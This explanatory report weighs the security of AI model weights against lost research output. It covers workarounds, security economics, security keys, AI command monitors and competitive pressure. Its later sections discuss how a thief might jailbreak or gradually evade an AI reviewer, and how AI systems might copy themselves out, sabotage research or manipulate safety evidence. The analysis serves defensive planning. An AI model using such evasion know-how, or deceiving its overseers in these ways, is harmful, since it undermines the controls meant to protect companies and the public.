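The same work warned that systems become much more complicated when permissions change during use. Whether an employee can read a file then depends on more than the file's current permissions, because the employee might be able to change those permissions, or change the list of people who may change them.

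Hospitals struggle to match access to each person's work, even though medical jobs are fairly well defined. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues describe trainee doctors who move to a new department every 30 days. If a hospital limits them to their current department's records, it has to change their access every month, and they can't open a former patient's record when a colleague asks for advice. An infectious disease specialist may also sit on the committee that reviews medication errors, and so need access to the pharmacy's system.

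A company can give people too little access and too much at the same time. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. One employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the necessary systems, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting access. Another said that five or six people who had left the company or changed jobs within it still had a password.

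Access is harder to plan in research than in either of these workplaces. A trainee doctor moves between departments on a timetable, but a researcher can't settle on the next experiment until they have the result of the last one. Suppose a project will need ten datasets. The manager can identify six of them at the start and knows only that the other four will come from a group of 40. If the manager grants access to only the six, the researcher has to stop and ask four times. Granting access to all 46 avoids these interruptions, but it lets an intruder in the researcher's account reach 36 datasets that the project doesn't need.

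This difficulty mostly disappears where work is predictable. Payroll staff open the same files every month, and a system that runs a finished model needs the same weights every day, so a company can specify almost exactly what access each needs. Least privilege is still useful in research, but researchers have to request more access and wait for it each time a result surprises them.

### Attackers choose the easiest way in

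Suppose a thief has a 30% chance of stealing the weights by hacking a company's software, a 20% chance by bribing an employee and a 10% chance by taking a storage drive. If the company improves its software until hacking has only a 1% chance, a well-informed thief will switch to bribery and still have a 20% chance. To get the risk below 5%, the company has to defend against all three routes, which means restricting people who have nothing to do with the software.

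Guarding only one route can be a complete waste of effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, gives the example of rules that require long, complicated passwords. Such rules don't help against a fake website that tricks people into entering their password, or against software that records what they type, because in both cases the thief gets the whole password, however complicated it is.

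Companies don't know which route a thief will try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack the access governments have to classified intelligence about threats. Without it, a company has to prepare for many attacks that nobody is planning. According to the report, closing the industry's security gaps would probably take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, although companies could make some improvements fairly quickly if they worked together.

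Security rules apply even to people whose work a thief wouldn't want, because an intruder might get in through a lawyer's laptop, just as Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through its office software.

Still, people often exaggerate the importance of the weakest point, because it matters only if it leads to something valuable. If the canteen's booking system has no connection to the rest of the network, an intruder there can't get much of value. A company can isolate the weights, as in the weight enclave, and leave the canteen's system unchanged. That moves most of the burden onto the people who work with the weights. How much work the company loses then depends on how many people need to cross the boundary, and how often.

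### People run out of patience

Employees will also put only a limited amount of effort into security. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that people weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and the company, and comply only up to a certain point. The researchers called this limit the compliance budget and argued that companies should manage it like a financial budget. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides summarising the idea, adds that perceived effort matters more than measurable effort, and that it builds up from one task to the next.

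The effort of following security rules adds up, so adding one rule can cause people to break another. Suppose an engineer will tolerate 20 minutes of security tasks a day and existing rules already take 18. If the company adds a five-minute daily check, the engineer has to drop three minutes of security tasks. The engineer will probably drop whatever is easiest to skip unnoticed, which may be more important than the new check.

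Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is or whether it is fixed. People might tolerate more once they understand why a rule exists. There is much better evidence that they do reach a limit. In the interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, 108 of the 118 participants said they took active steps to protect sensitive information, but many also described getting round the official rules.

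| What participants described | Participants out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed down their main task | 47 |
| They used unofficial methods when security blocked their work | 43 |
| Slow IT support or slow access forced them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts to get information | 13 |
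| They kept working files on their own laptops because of connection problems | 12 |

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the workarounds employees devise, often to stay secure while still getting their work done. One participant copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, wrongly believing this was safe. Another asked outsiders to disguise blocked attachments as a different file type, but an attacker could use the same trick to send malicious software. At an AI company, employees who keep working files on their laptops could put model weights on a machine that is easy to steal.

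The participants were volunteers from one company, so the counts don't show how common workarounds are elsewhere. The counts may also be too low, since the interviewers didn't press people to admit to breaking rules.

Koppel and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of hospital workers and concluded that working around security rules was normal. They saw passwords on sticky notes and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. At one hospital, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away from a computer. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent logouts. One doctor, whose dictation system locked after five minutes, estimated that logging back in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day. The staff knew that security mattered, but they gave priority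 to treating their patients.

### How a stricter rule can make security worse

Workarounds can cancel out the benefit of a stricter rule, such as a shorter delay before computer screens lock. Suppose 100 employees each leave their desk for an hour a day. If every computer locks after 15 minutes, passers-by have 1,500 minutes a day in which they could use an unattended computer. The company then shortens the delay to two minutes. Seventy employees accept the change, which leaves their computers open for a combined 140 minutes. The other 30 find the new rule unbearable and keep their computers from locking, which leaves them open for the full hour, or 1,800 minutes combined. The stricter rule has increased the daily exposure from 1,500 minutes to 1,940.

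In this example, the shorter delay makes security worse if more than about 22% of employees defeat the lock. The company may not notice, because its settings still show a two-minute delay on every computer.

Workarounds also make attacks harder to detect and investigate. If employees borrow each other's accounts, the company's records show the wrong person. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that widespread rule-breaking creates so much unusual activity that signs of a real attack are difficult to spot. When so many people break the rules, punishing them all is also impractical.

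A company can make some rules almost impossible to avoid, for example by limiting outgoing data in hardware or having guards search people for phones. These measures can still frustrate people, who may respond by asking a colleague with more access to run things for them, or by changing jobs. Limited patience is therefore a strong argument against rules that depend on cooperation, such as locking screens and writing honest justifications, and a weaker one against physical barriers. Kirlappos and colleagues go further and reject the idea that security has to compete with usability, a claim that depends on how much can be achieved through better design.

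### When ignoring the advice makes sense

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ordinary internet users often have good reason to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows it spends time and effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few people who would otherwise have become victims. Security teams often assume instead that people who ignore their advice are lazy or don't understand the danger.

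Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day to follow would waste more time than the attack does, even if it worked perfectly. More generally, advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley applied this to advice about checking web addresses to spot fake sites. He estimated that such sites cost Americans $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. If they each spent a minute a day checking addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses. Banks also refunded most victims, so many users had almost nothing to gain from checking.

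The figures are old, and Herley acknowledged that good data on attacks were scarce. He claimed that the advice cost more than it saved, not that it was useless. He blamed this cost partly on security specialists' habit of describing the worst that could happen, when users care about what usually happens.

The result is very different for an AI company. If a theft would cost the company $20 billion, a rule that cuts the yearly risk by one percentage point saves an average of $200 million a year. In a company of 2,000 people, that is $100,000 a year for each employee, which would justify a lot of inconvenience. But the company gets most of that benefit, while its employees put up with most of the inconvenience. An engineer who skips a check saves ten minutes and almost certainly won't cause a theft. It can therefore make sense for each employee to ignore a rule even when the company is right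 to have it.

### Each further step buys less

A computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground is perfectly secure, but nobody can use it. Gordon and Loeb (2002) use this example in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, which models how far short of perfect security a company should stop. Their model has become a standard starting point for research on security spending.

Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks, and let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds with the company's current protection. The expected loss is then *vL*. If the company spends a further amount *z* on security, the chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit of the spending is

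(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before, because a company can fix the easiest problems first. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, uses the example of an invented appliance manufacturer. One of the company's databases has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. The guide assumes that spending *z* million dollars on security divides this loss by 1 + *z*.

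| Total spending | Expected loss | Saved by the last $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | |
| $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $3 million | $5 million | $1.7 million |
| $4 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| $5 million | $3.3 million | $0.7 million |

The manufacturer should stop at $4 million and accept the remaining risk. A fifth million would make the database safer but cost more than it saved.

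Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending almost 50%, and others that justify almost 100% if one technical condition is relaxed slightly. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original families describes a real company. An AI company therefore shouldn't treat 37% as a limit on its security budget.

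Gordon and Loeb also assumed diminishing returns rather than discovering them. The assumption is plausible when a company fixes a series of separate problems, but it can fail when an attacker can choose between routes. If a thief can choose any one of three routes, each with a 30% chance of success, securing two leaves the risk at 30%, and securing the third removes nearly all of it.

### An example for an AI company

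The same reasoning applies when security reduces research output instead of costing money. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's research output is worth $10 billion a year and that a theft of its weights would cost it $20 billion. The company is considering a set of moderate controls and a set of severe ones that it could add later.

| | Moderate controls | Severe controls, added later |
|---|---|---|
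| Yearly risk of theft | Falls from 10% to 4% | Falls from 4% to 1% |
| Average loss avoided each year | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Research output lost each year | 5%, or $0.5 billion | Another 25%, or $2.5 billion |
| Net result each year | Gain of $0.7 billion | Loss of $1.9 billion |
| Controls pay if a theft would cost more than | $8.3 billion | $83 billion |

The moderate controls cost about $83 million for each percentage point of risk they remove, and the severe ones cost ten times as much. The company should adopt only the moderate controls. If it judged both sets as one package, it would see a loss of $3 billion of output to save $1.8 billion, and might reject the moderate controls along with the severe ones.

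The moderate controls would still be worth their cost if they worked much less well than estimated, cutting the risk by only 2.5 percentage points instead of six. The severe controls would not be worth their cost even if they removed the remaining 4% risk completely, because that would save only $0.8 billion.

The result is much more sensitive to the productivity cost, for which AI developers have published no figure. If the severe controls reduced research output by 5% instead of 25%, they would save $0.6 billion at a cost of $0.5 billion, so the company should adopt them.

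### Where the calculation is weak

The theft probabilities are guesses, and the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence about the risk. If five companies each faced an 18% risk of theft every year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them had a theft in three years.

The risk is also likely to change from month to month. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) extended the model to attacks that come in bursts, for example after hackers discover a new flaw. In their simulations, a defender who adjusted spending as attacks arrived did better than one who chose a fixed level. An AI company can shorten access permissions within a day of learning about a new flaw, but it can't build a weight enclave that quickly, so it has to decide on the most disruptive measures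 long before it knows how badly it will need them. Callegaro and colleagues assumed that attacks don't become more damaging during a burst. They acknowledged that this may be unrealistic, but there was too little public data on losses to do better.

Experience doesn't correct these guesses very well, because nobody sees the thefts that security prevents, while researchers notice delays every day. In the example, a manager who scrapped the moderate controls would have a 73% chance of seeing no theft in the next three years, compared with 88% for a manager who kept them. Most managers who wrongly scrapped the controls would therefore see faster research and no theft, so their decision would appear to have been right.

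The bias can also be towards too much security. A head of security whose company loses its model weights may lose their job, but probably won't be blamed for an experiment that nobody ran. Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations still didn't track how much effort security demanded of their staff. Whether a company ends up with too little security or too much may depend on who has the final say, the research managers or the security team.

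Finally, an average may be the wrong way to judge a rare disaster. Gordon and Loeb assume a company is indifferent between losing $1 billion for certain and a 5% chance of losing $20 billion. If losing $20 billion would bankrupt it, the company might sensibly pay more than $1 billion to avoid that risk, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Gordon and Loeb accept this and say their model doesn't cover catastrophic losses or the protection of national assets.

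In the example, the severe controls are worthwhile if the company considers a dollar lost through theft at least 4.2 times as bad as a dollar of lost research. That ratio is high for a company that could survive the theft, but not obviously unreasonable for one that couldn't. The $20 billion also leaves out any harm a thief does to people outside the company. Including that harm would strengthen the case for severe controls from society's point of view.

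## Can better design or AI supervision make strong security cheaper?

Some specialists think the conflict between security and ease of use is largely a myth. They include Angela Sasse, who worked on the studies of the compliance budget and shadow security. *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths* (Sasse, Smith and colleagues, 2016) discusses how the idea of a conflict arose. If they are right, an AI company could protect its weights much better, without slowing its researchers down, just by designing its controls more carefully.

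### Controls that waste effort

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar case in the same issue of the journal. In Schneier on Security's *Security Design* (2016), he argued that treating security and usability as alternatives produces systems that offer neither. One of his examples is the password for a website visited once or twice a year. Hardly anyone remembers it, so people click the "forgotten password" link. The site is then only as secure as their email account, and the password has mainly wasted their time. Automatic updates are a better design because they fix software flaws without anyone having to remember to install them.

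Sasse (2017) advised designers not to waste people's effort and attention or disrupt what they are doing. By that standard, a control is badly designed if another would protect just as well and require less work. A company can replace such controls without weakening security, but once it has replaced them all, any further protection has to come from controls that interfere with work.

The invented figures below show the difference.

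| Arrangement | Research output lost | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| A. One-time login codes, and updates that staff install themselves | 3% | 10% |
| B. Security keys and automatic updates | 2% | 7% |
| C. The same as B, plus a colleague's approval for access to the weights | 6% | 4% |
| D. The same as C, plus a ban on interactive coding near the weights | 25% | 2% |

A company with arrangement A can improve its security and do more research by moving to B, so it doesn't yet have to trade one for the other. A company that already has B can't reduce its risk further without losing some research.

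Most critics of the idea of a trade-off would probably accept this. Smith, who took part in the 2016 discussion of the trade-off as a myth, later co-wrote eight principles of usable security for software developers "who must weigh usability and security tradeoffs" (Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith, 2023).

Better design can also cost the employer money even when it saves staff time. Parkin (2025) argues in *When User Needs Meet Power* that researchers too often assume everyone will welcome an easier system. A security manager may lack the budget or skills to provide one, or may have other priorities. When researchers recommended that organisations stop requiring regular password changes, some only made the changes less frequent.

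### Google's security keys

Google moved from A towards B with its login system. Many companies ask staff for a second proof of identity besides the password. The most common kind is a one-time code from a text message or phone app (Krebs on Security, 2018). Codes take time to type, and they don't stop phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into handing over their login details, because the fake site can ask for the code too.

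Google replaced the codes with security keys, small devices that plug into a computer's USB port. When an employee registers a key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers, gives one to the website and keeps the other secret. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to. When the employee touches the key, it signs the challenge with its secret number, and the website can check the signature with the number it already has.

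If the employee is on a fake site, the address doesn't match and the key doesn't sign, even if the employee notices nothing wrong. The key checks the address in well under a second. By Herley's figures, checking web addresses by eye took people far more time than it saved them.

*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's experience with security keys among more than 50,000 employees. Over two days, employees who used keys logged in markedly faster than those who used codes. About 3% of logins with codes failed, and none with keys did. Support requests rose slightly while Google was handing out the keys and then fell, and codes caused more requests than keys at every stage. Google's support staff estimated that the switch to keys saved them thousands of hours a year.

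Some of the time saved came from small details. Most employees got a tiny key that stayed in the computer, so they didn't have to find it and plug it in. With the older USB devices, people also had to click on the right box first and press Enter afterwards.

The support hours saved are a small part of the benefit. Even 5,000 hours a year would be only six minutes per employee. If the keys also saved each employee ten seconds a day at login, the total would be about 139 hours a day, or more than 30,000 hours over a working year. Google spent more on hardware, however, because a key cost about as much as one of the older devices and employees needed two on average, one for each computer.

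Lang and colleagues worked for Google, which had helped to develop the keys, and their two-day sample may overrepresent people who log in often and are therefore quick at it. They also couldn't measure the security benefit, because it consists of attacks that didn't succeed. Still, the failure rates and support requests favour the keys, as the login times do, and it is hard to see what else would explain all three.

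An AI company can't expect many more gains of this size from its login system. Anthropic, for example, already requires security keys for access to weights. A key also only proves who is logging in, so it doesn't restrict what an engineer does afterwards, or what an intruder does on a computer where the engineer has already logged in.

### Using AI to do the checking

Controls that restrict authorised staff, such as two-party control, are expensive mainly because one person has to spend time checking another. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris proposed handing much of that checking to AI, in Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Others had suggested using AI to find and fix software flaws, whereas Shlegeris was interested in security policies that companies already knew would work but couldn't afford to staff. The proposal concentrates on insiders because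 most outside attackers have to impersonate one before they can do much.

Under the proposal, an AI reads every command an employee types, along with its context, before the computer runs it. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts somebody else at the company. If it looks only slightly odd, the command runs and the AI flags it for later review. This resembles two-party control, except that the second party is always available and checks everything.

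The delay should be small. If the check takes two seconds and an engineer types 300 commands a day, the engineer loses ten minutes, about 2% of the working day. The company could reduce this by checking only the potentially catastrophic commands before they run and the rest afterwards.

AI can also do sensitive tasks itself. An administrator who needs to change a setting on a server that holds weights can describe the change in ordinary English and have an AI make it. The company can then remove the administrator's own access to the server. Shlegeris thought this might be safer than monitoring, because a skilled insider could write a command whose harmful effect a monitor would miss. It is harder to hide a harmful effect in a plain request that an AI carries out.

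AI could also write detailed permissions. Least privilege works best when each program can access only the files it needs, but a single program may need 100 lines of rules, and an engineer has to run it repeatedly to find missing rules. Shlegeris says hardly anyone outside the military uses SELinux, a tool for setting such rules, because it is so annoying to configure. Companies that use this kind of tool at all tend to choose a simpler one with weaker protection. An AI could write and test the rules quickly, and might also adjust them as a project changes. A researcher who unexpectedly needed another dataset could then get it in seconds instead of waiting for a manager.

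Finally, AI could investigate alerts. Security software already detects many odd events, but a person has to work out why each one happened, often by reading unfamiliar code. Most companies don't have enough people to do this thoroughly.

Faster code checks would help most where researchers often wait for approval. If an AI could test and approve code in one minute instead of two hours, the interpretability researcher's 40 short experiments would take four hours instead of more than 83, only 40 minutes longer than with no approval step. The coding rule in a weight enclave would become a minor nuisance. But the company would have to trust an AI to decide which code may run alongside its most valuable files.

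Redwood Research's post is openly speculative. Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these methods would radically reduce overall risk, but he expected that a company with powerful enough AI could make it much harder for insiders to take large amounts of data. AI companies had no plans to do any of this at the time.

### A million actions a day

If a company's staff took a million actions a day on sensitive systems, checking each one for 30 seconds would require more than 1,000 full-time human reviewers. Having an AI read 2,000 tokens per action instead would cost less than $10,000 a day, at RAND's 2024 estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens.

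False alarms are a bigger expense. If the AI wrongly flags 0.1% of a million honest actions a day, it produces 1,000 alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, the full-time work of about 21 people. Staff whose commands the AI has blocked also have to wait.

The company could have a second AI triage the alerts, which means investigating them and closing those with an innocent explanation. If it closes 95% of them, 50 a day are left, which one person can handle. With so few alerts reaching people, the company could also use a much more sensitive monitor. The table uses assumed rates: the normal monitor flags 80% of real thefts, the sensitive one flags 95%, and the second AI wrongly closes one in ten alerts about real thefts.

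| Monitor | Alerts a day | Alerts that reach a person | Full-time reviewers | Real thefts that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no triage | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 80% |
| Normal, AI closes 95% of alerts | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 72% |
| Sensitive, no triage | 10,000 | 10,000 | 208 | 95% |
| Sensitive, AI closes 99.5% of alerts | 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 86% |

On these figures, a sensitive monitor with AI triage and one reviewer catches more thefts than the normal monitor with 21 reviewers. Adding triage to the normal monitor saves labour but lets more thefts through.

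The result depends on how often the second AI closes an alert caused by a real theft, which is hard to measure because real thefts are so rare. If one thief a year sets off an alert, the reviewer sees roughly 12,500 false alarms for each real one, even after triage. Sasse blames frequent false alarms for people's habit of dismissing computer warnings without reading them, and a bored reviewer could easily do the same. The company would need to test both the AI and the reviewer by staging thefts.

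The table is also based on the assumption that the two AIs make unrelated mistakes. If they are copies of the same model, a thief who finds a way to make an action look innocent to one has probably fooled the other. Using different models would help, as would giving the second AI information the first one didn't have, such as whether the employee's project requires the files.

A patient thief might also spread the theft over many actions, each harmless on its own. A monitor that looks at one command at a time won't detect this, so the company has to keep a record of everything and look for patterns across weeks or months.

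### What AI companies have done since

Anthropic already has Claude help with routine code reviews. Its roadmap also sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development work, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI will search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, recommends that developers whose AI can automate research guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This goes further than ASL-3, under which Anthropic made no promise to stop staff who can get access to the weights. The policy presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, not as a promise by Anthropic alone.

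Checking records afterwards doesn't slow anybody down, so it should disrupt researchers less than a system that approves each command, but it can't stop a theft that takes an hour. A central record of all important research would also be extremely valuable to a thief, particularly one looking for research ideas. A company that divides its research into compartments and then copies all of it into one set of logs loses some of the protection the compartments gave, unless it guards the logs at least as well as the most secret compartment.

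Extra review may also find nothing new. Anthropic ran an oversight process on a sample of its training data to check that the data matched the published principles for Claude's behaviour. The process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely, which saved work. The result could mean that the data was fine or that the process missed the same problems as the other reviews.

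### Machine-checked proofs

Another way to reduce the burden of security is to make the software itself more reliable. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program can never do a particular thing, such as read memory it shouldn't, and another program checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every input of the kind it describes, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

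Verifying ordinary software is far too slow when people write the proofs. The core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. If AI writes the proofs and repairs any flaws that stop them from working, a company could afford to verify much more of its software.

A big advantage of these proofs over AI monitoring is that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them, because the checking program rejects a faulty proof whoever produced it. People still have to check that the proof covers what they need it to cover. For example, a proof might rule out memory errors only for inputs up to a set size and only while the program does one thing at a time.

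Researchers would hardly notice the change, except that they might have fewer urgent fixes to install. If the company could prove that the software around a weight enclave lets out only text, it might also relax some of the rules for the enclave's users. But a proof about software can't show that an engineer with permission to copy the weights has a good reason to copy them.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

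A company can encrypt weights in storage, but it normally has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, anyone who controls the computer may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware that protects data while the computer is using it.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend a design for SL5 in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip. The chip decrypts them internally, does the calculations, and encrypts anything it sends back through the host computer, the ordinary machine it is attached to. An intruder who took over the host would see only encrypted data, as would the technicians who maintain it, so a company might be able to exempt some of those technicians from the strictest vetting.

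Chips on sale in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft, fell short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers also didn't claim to protect against physical tampering. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor, but it isn't a commercial product. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so an AI company that wants them by 2029 has to ask for them long before then.

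The encryption wouldn't affect researchers who only run the model, but it would affect interpretability researchers, who need to see the numbers inside the chip. Somebody would have to decide which numbers may leave the chip unencrypted, and would again face the original problem of telling honest work from theft.

More than 20 specialists ranked areas of work for *AI Security Priorities*. They considered all these measures important, but none was among the six areas they thought most cost-effective, which included shared guidance and plans for responding to incidents. They put permission systems for AI agents third in importance, confidential computing fourth, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that sell related services. According to Anthropic's archive of past goals, its early list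 of ambitious projects included a study of using confidential computing throughout its research, but the company chose two other projects.

### Can the reviewer be trusted?

An AI reviewer creates a new weakness, because a thief may be able to trick it. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model ignores its rules. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that no classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) is perfect, and that outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against its own.

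Finding jailbreaks is also getting faster. By October 2026 Anthropic had built an automated system to look for them, and compared it with people who had been competing for rewards. Across 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and equalled it once. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. A company can use such a system to find and repair weaknesses in its AI reviewer before anyone exploits them, but a well-funded thief could build one too.

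Shlegeris answers that a thief inside the company can't practise safely. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the reviewer and a 50% chance of getting the thief caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. A thief who keeps trying has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before being caught. Someone who could safely make 100 attempts at home would have a 63% chance of finding one that works. The argument is therefore much stronger if the company uses a reviewer that outsiders can't access. Shlegeris acknowledges that a spy can experiment on public models at home, and that some of what works on those may also work on the company's model.

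The company can also hide the thief's words from the AI reviewer. To investigate an unusual data transfer, the AI may only need to know the transfer's time, size and destination, which leave little room for a persuasive message.

An AI reviewer that is itself untrustworthy is a harder problem. Shlegeris deliberately assumed that the AI wasn't trying to undermine security. A company that isn't sure of this can use a weaker model that it trusts to monitor the stronger one, or test how the stronger model behaves when it appears able to misbehave undetected. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once AI does much of the research, AI systems might also manipulate the evidence that people use to judge whether those systems are safe. A company that had replaced most of its human reviewers would have few independent ways to detect this.

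### AI agents need access too

AI agents do a growing share of research at AI companies, and they need access to code, data and sometimes weights for the same reasons the people they work for do. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might try to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft leaves specific protections against this threat for later versions. Shlegeris pointed out that all four of his suggestions would work on AI agents as well as on people.

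AI agents are in some ways easier to restrict than people. An agent created for one task can start with only the permissions it needs and lose them when it finishes. It also has no compliance budget to exhaust. But restrictions still slow research. If an agent stops every few minutes because it lacks a permission, either the task takes longer or an engineer has to step in, and engineers in a hurry will be tempted to give their agents access to everything.

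Agents also produce far more actions to check. If 10,000 of them each took one action every five seconds around the clock, they would take about 173 million actions a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would need 3,600 full-time reviewers, and it would still need 180 if AI triage closed 95% of the alerts. The company would have to cut false alarms much further or let AI make most of the final decisions.

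The strictest security levels can also rule out AI tools that make security less burdensome. RAND's ISL4 rules already exclude coding assistants that run on another firm's servers. In an isolated network, the reviewing AI has to run inside it, on chips that researchers would like to use for experiments. Text from outside could contain instructions meant to mislead the AI, and Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to screen incoming data reliably against a sophisticated attacker. An AI developer can at least use its own model as a reviewer, whereas a small laboratory or a hospital would probably have to rent one from an outside provider.

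### Stronger attackers

Attackers get better AI as well. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI can help them find weaknesses and attack on a larger scale. Cathedral's agents have already shown how quickly AI can get into a company's office software.

If an AI could attempt a skilled break-in with $200 worth of computing, $1 million would pay for 5,000 attempts. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that only a few organisations can afford highly skilled attacks, and prices that low would undermine it.

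AI also helps defenders. A company whose own AI read every command could cut off a suspicious account within seconds. It could also use AI to find flaws in its network before attackers do, although it would have to repair nearly all of them, and an attacker may need only one.

AI's effect on the productivity lost to security depends on whether it makes protection less burdensome faster than it makes attacks more dangerous. Suppose better attacks double every risk in the table of arrangements A to D. A company with arrangement B then faces a yearly risk of 14% instead of 7%. To return to roughly its earlier risk, it has to adopt arrangement C, which now has a risk of 8% and would normally lose the company another 4% of its research. If AI reviewers halve that extra loss, the company still loses 4% of its research in total, up from 2%.

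## How does competition affect how much security a company accepts?

AI developers are in a close race, so any security measure that slows one of them down gives the others time to catch up. But a company can lose its lead if its weights are stolen, so competition also gives it a reason to protect them.

### Two ways to lose a lead

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and has a 50% chance of having its weights stolen over the next year. If a theft would end the lead, the developer's expected lead at the end of the year is two months.

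The developer could adopt security measures that cut the risk to 10% but slow its research. If research runs 10% slower for a year, the company loses 1.2 months of progress and its lead shrinks from four months to 2.8. It has a 90% chance of keeping that lead, so the expected lead is about 2.5 months, which is better than two months.

| Slowdown from the new measures | Lead after a year without a theft | Chance of no theft | Expected lead |
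|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 4.0 months | 50% | 2.0 months |
| 5% | 3.4 months | 90% | 3.1 months |
| 10% | 2.8 months | 90% | 2.5 months |
| 15% | 2.2 months | 90% | 2.0 months |
| 20% | 1.6 months | 90% | 1.4 months |

For a lead of *L* months, a slowdown *s* and a yearly chance of theft *p*, the expected lead is

(1 − *p*) × (*L* − 12*s*)

With these figures, the measures help the company only if they slow its research by less than about 15%.

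That limit depends heavily on how far ahead the company is. With a lead of a year, it could accept a slowdown of up to 44% for the same reduction in risk, but with a lead of one month it could accept less than 4%. A company in a closer race will therefore want less security, although its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. The limit also depends on how likely the company thinks a theft is. If it believes the measures would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, it should accept a slowdown only if it is less than 3%.

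The example probably overstates how much of its lead the company would lose in a theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights might not share them with the company's nearest commercial rival, and would need a great many chips to make full use of them. The company would then keep much of its lead and have less reason to slow down, but other people would still face whatever the thief did with the model.

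If the rival had to adopt the same measures, both companies would slow down equally and the lead would stay at four months. Even with a 20% slowdown, the expected lead would be 3.6 months instead of 1.4.

### Harm that falls on other people

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study of model weights, gives two reasons why market forces won't produce enough security. First, a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't. Second, the company suffers only a fraction of the harm from a security failure. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling a system, in an AI model and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

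Economists call harm of this kind an externality. In the earlier cost example, the severe controls were worth adopting only if a theft would do more than $83 billion of damage. The company itself stood to lose $20 billion. If a theft would also cost everyone else $70 billion, the controls would be worth having for society as a whole, but the company would still lose money by adopting them.

Ending competition between AI companies would only partly fix weak security. A company without rivals would still protect its model weights too little. Competition can make the problem worse, because even a company that cared a great deal about outsiders might limit its security for fear of falling behind.

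Courts could make a developer pay for some of the damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers liability a vital tool but agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it can't ensure safety by itself. Liability seems particularly weak against theft of weights, because the victims may never find out which company's model harmed them, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

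### When competition raises standards

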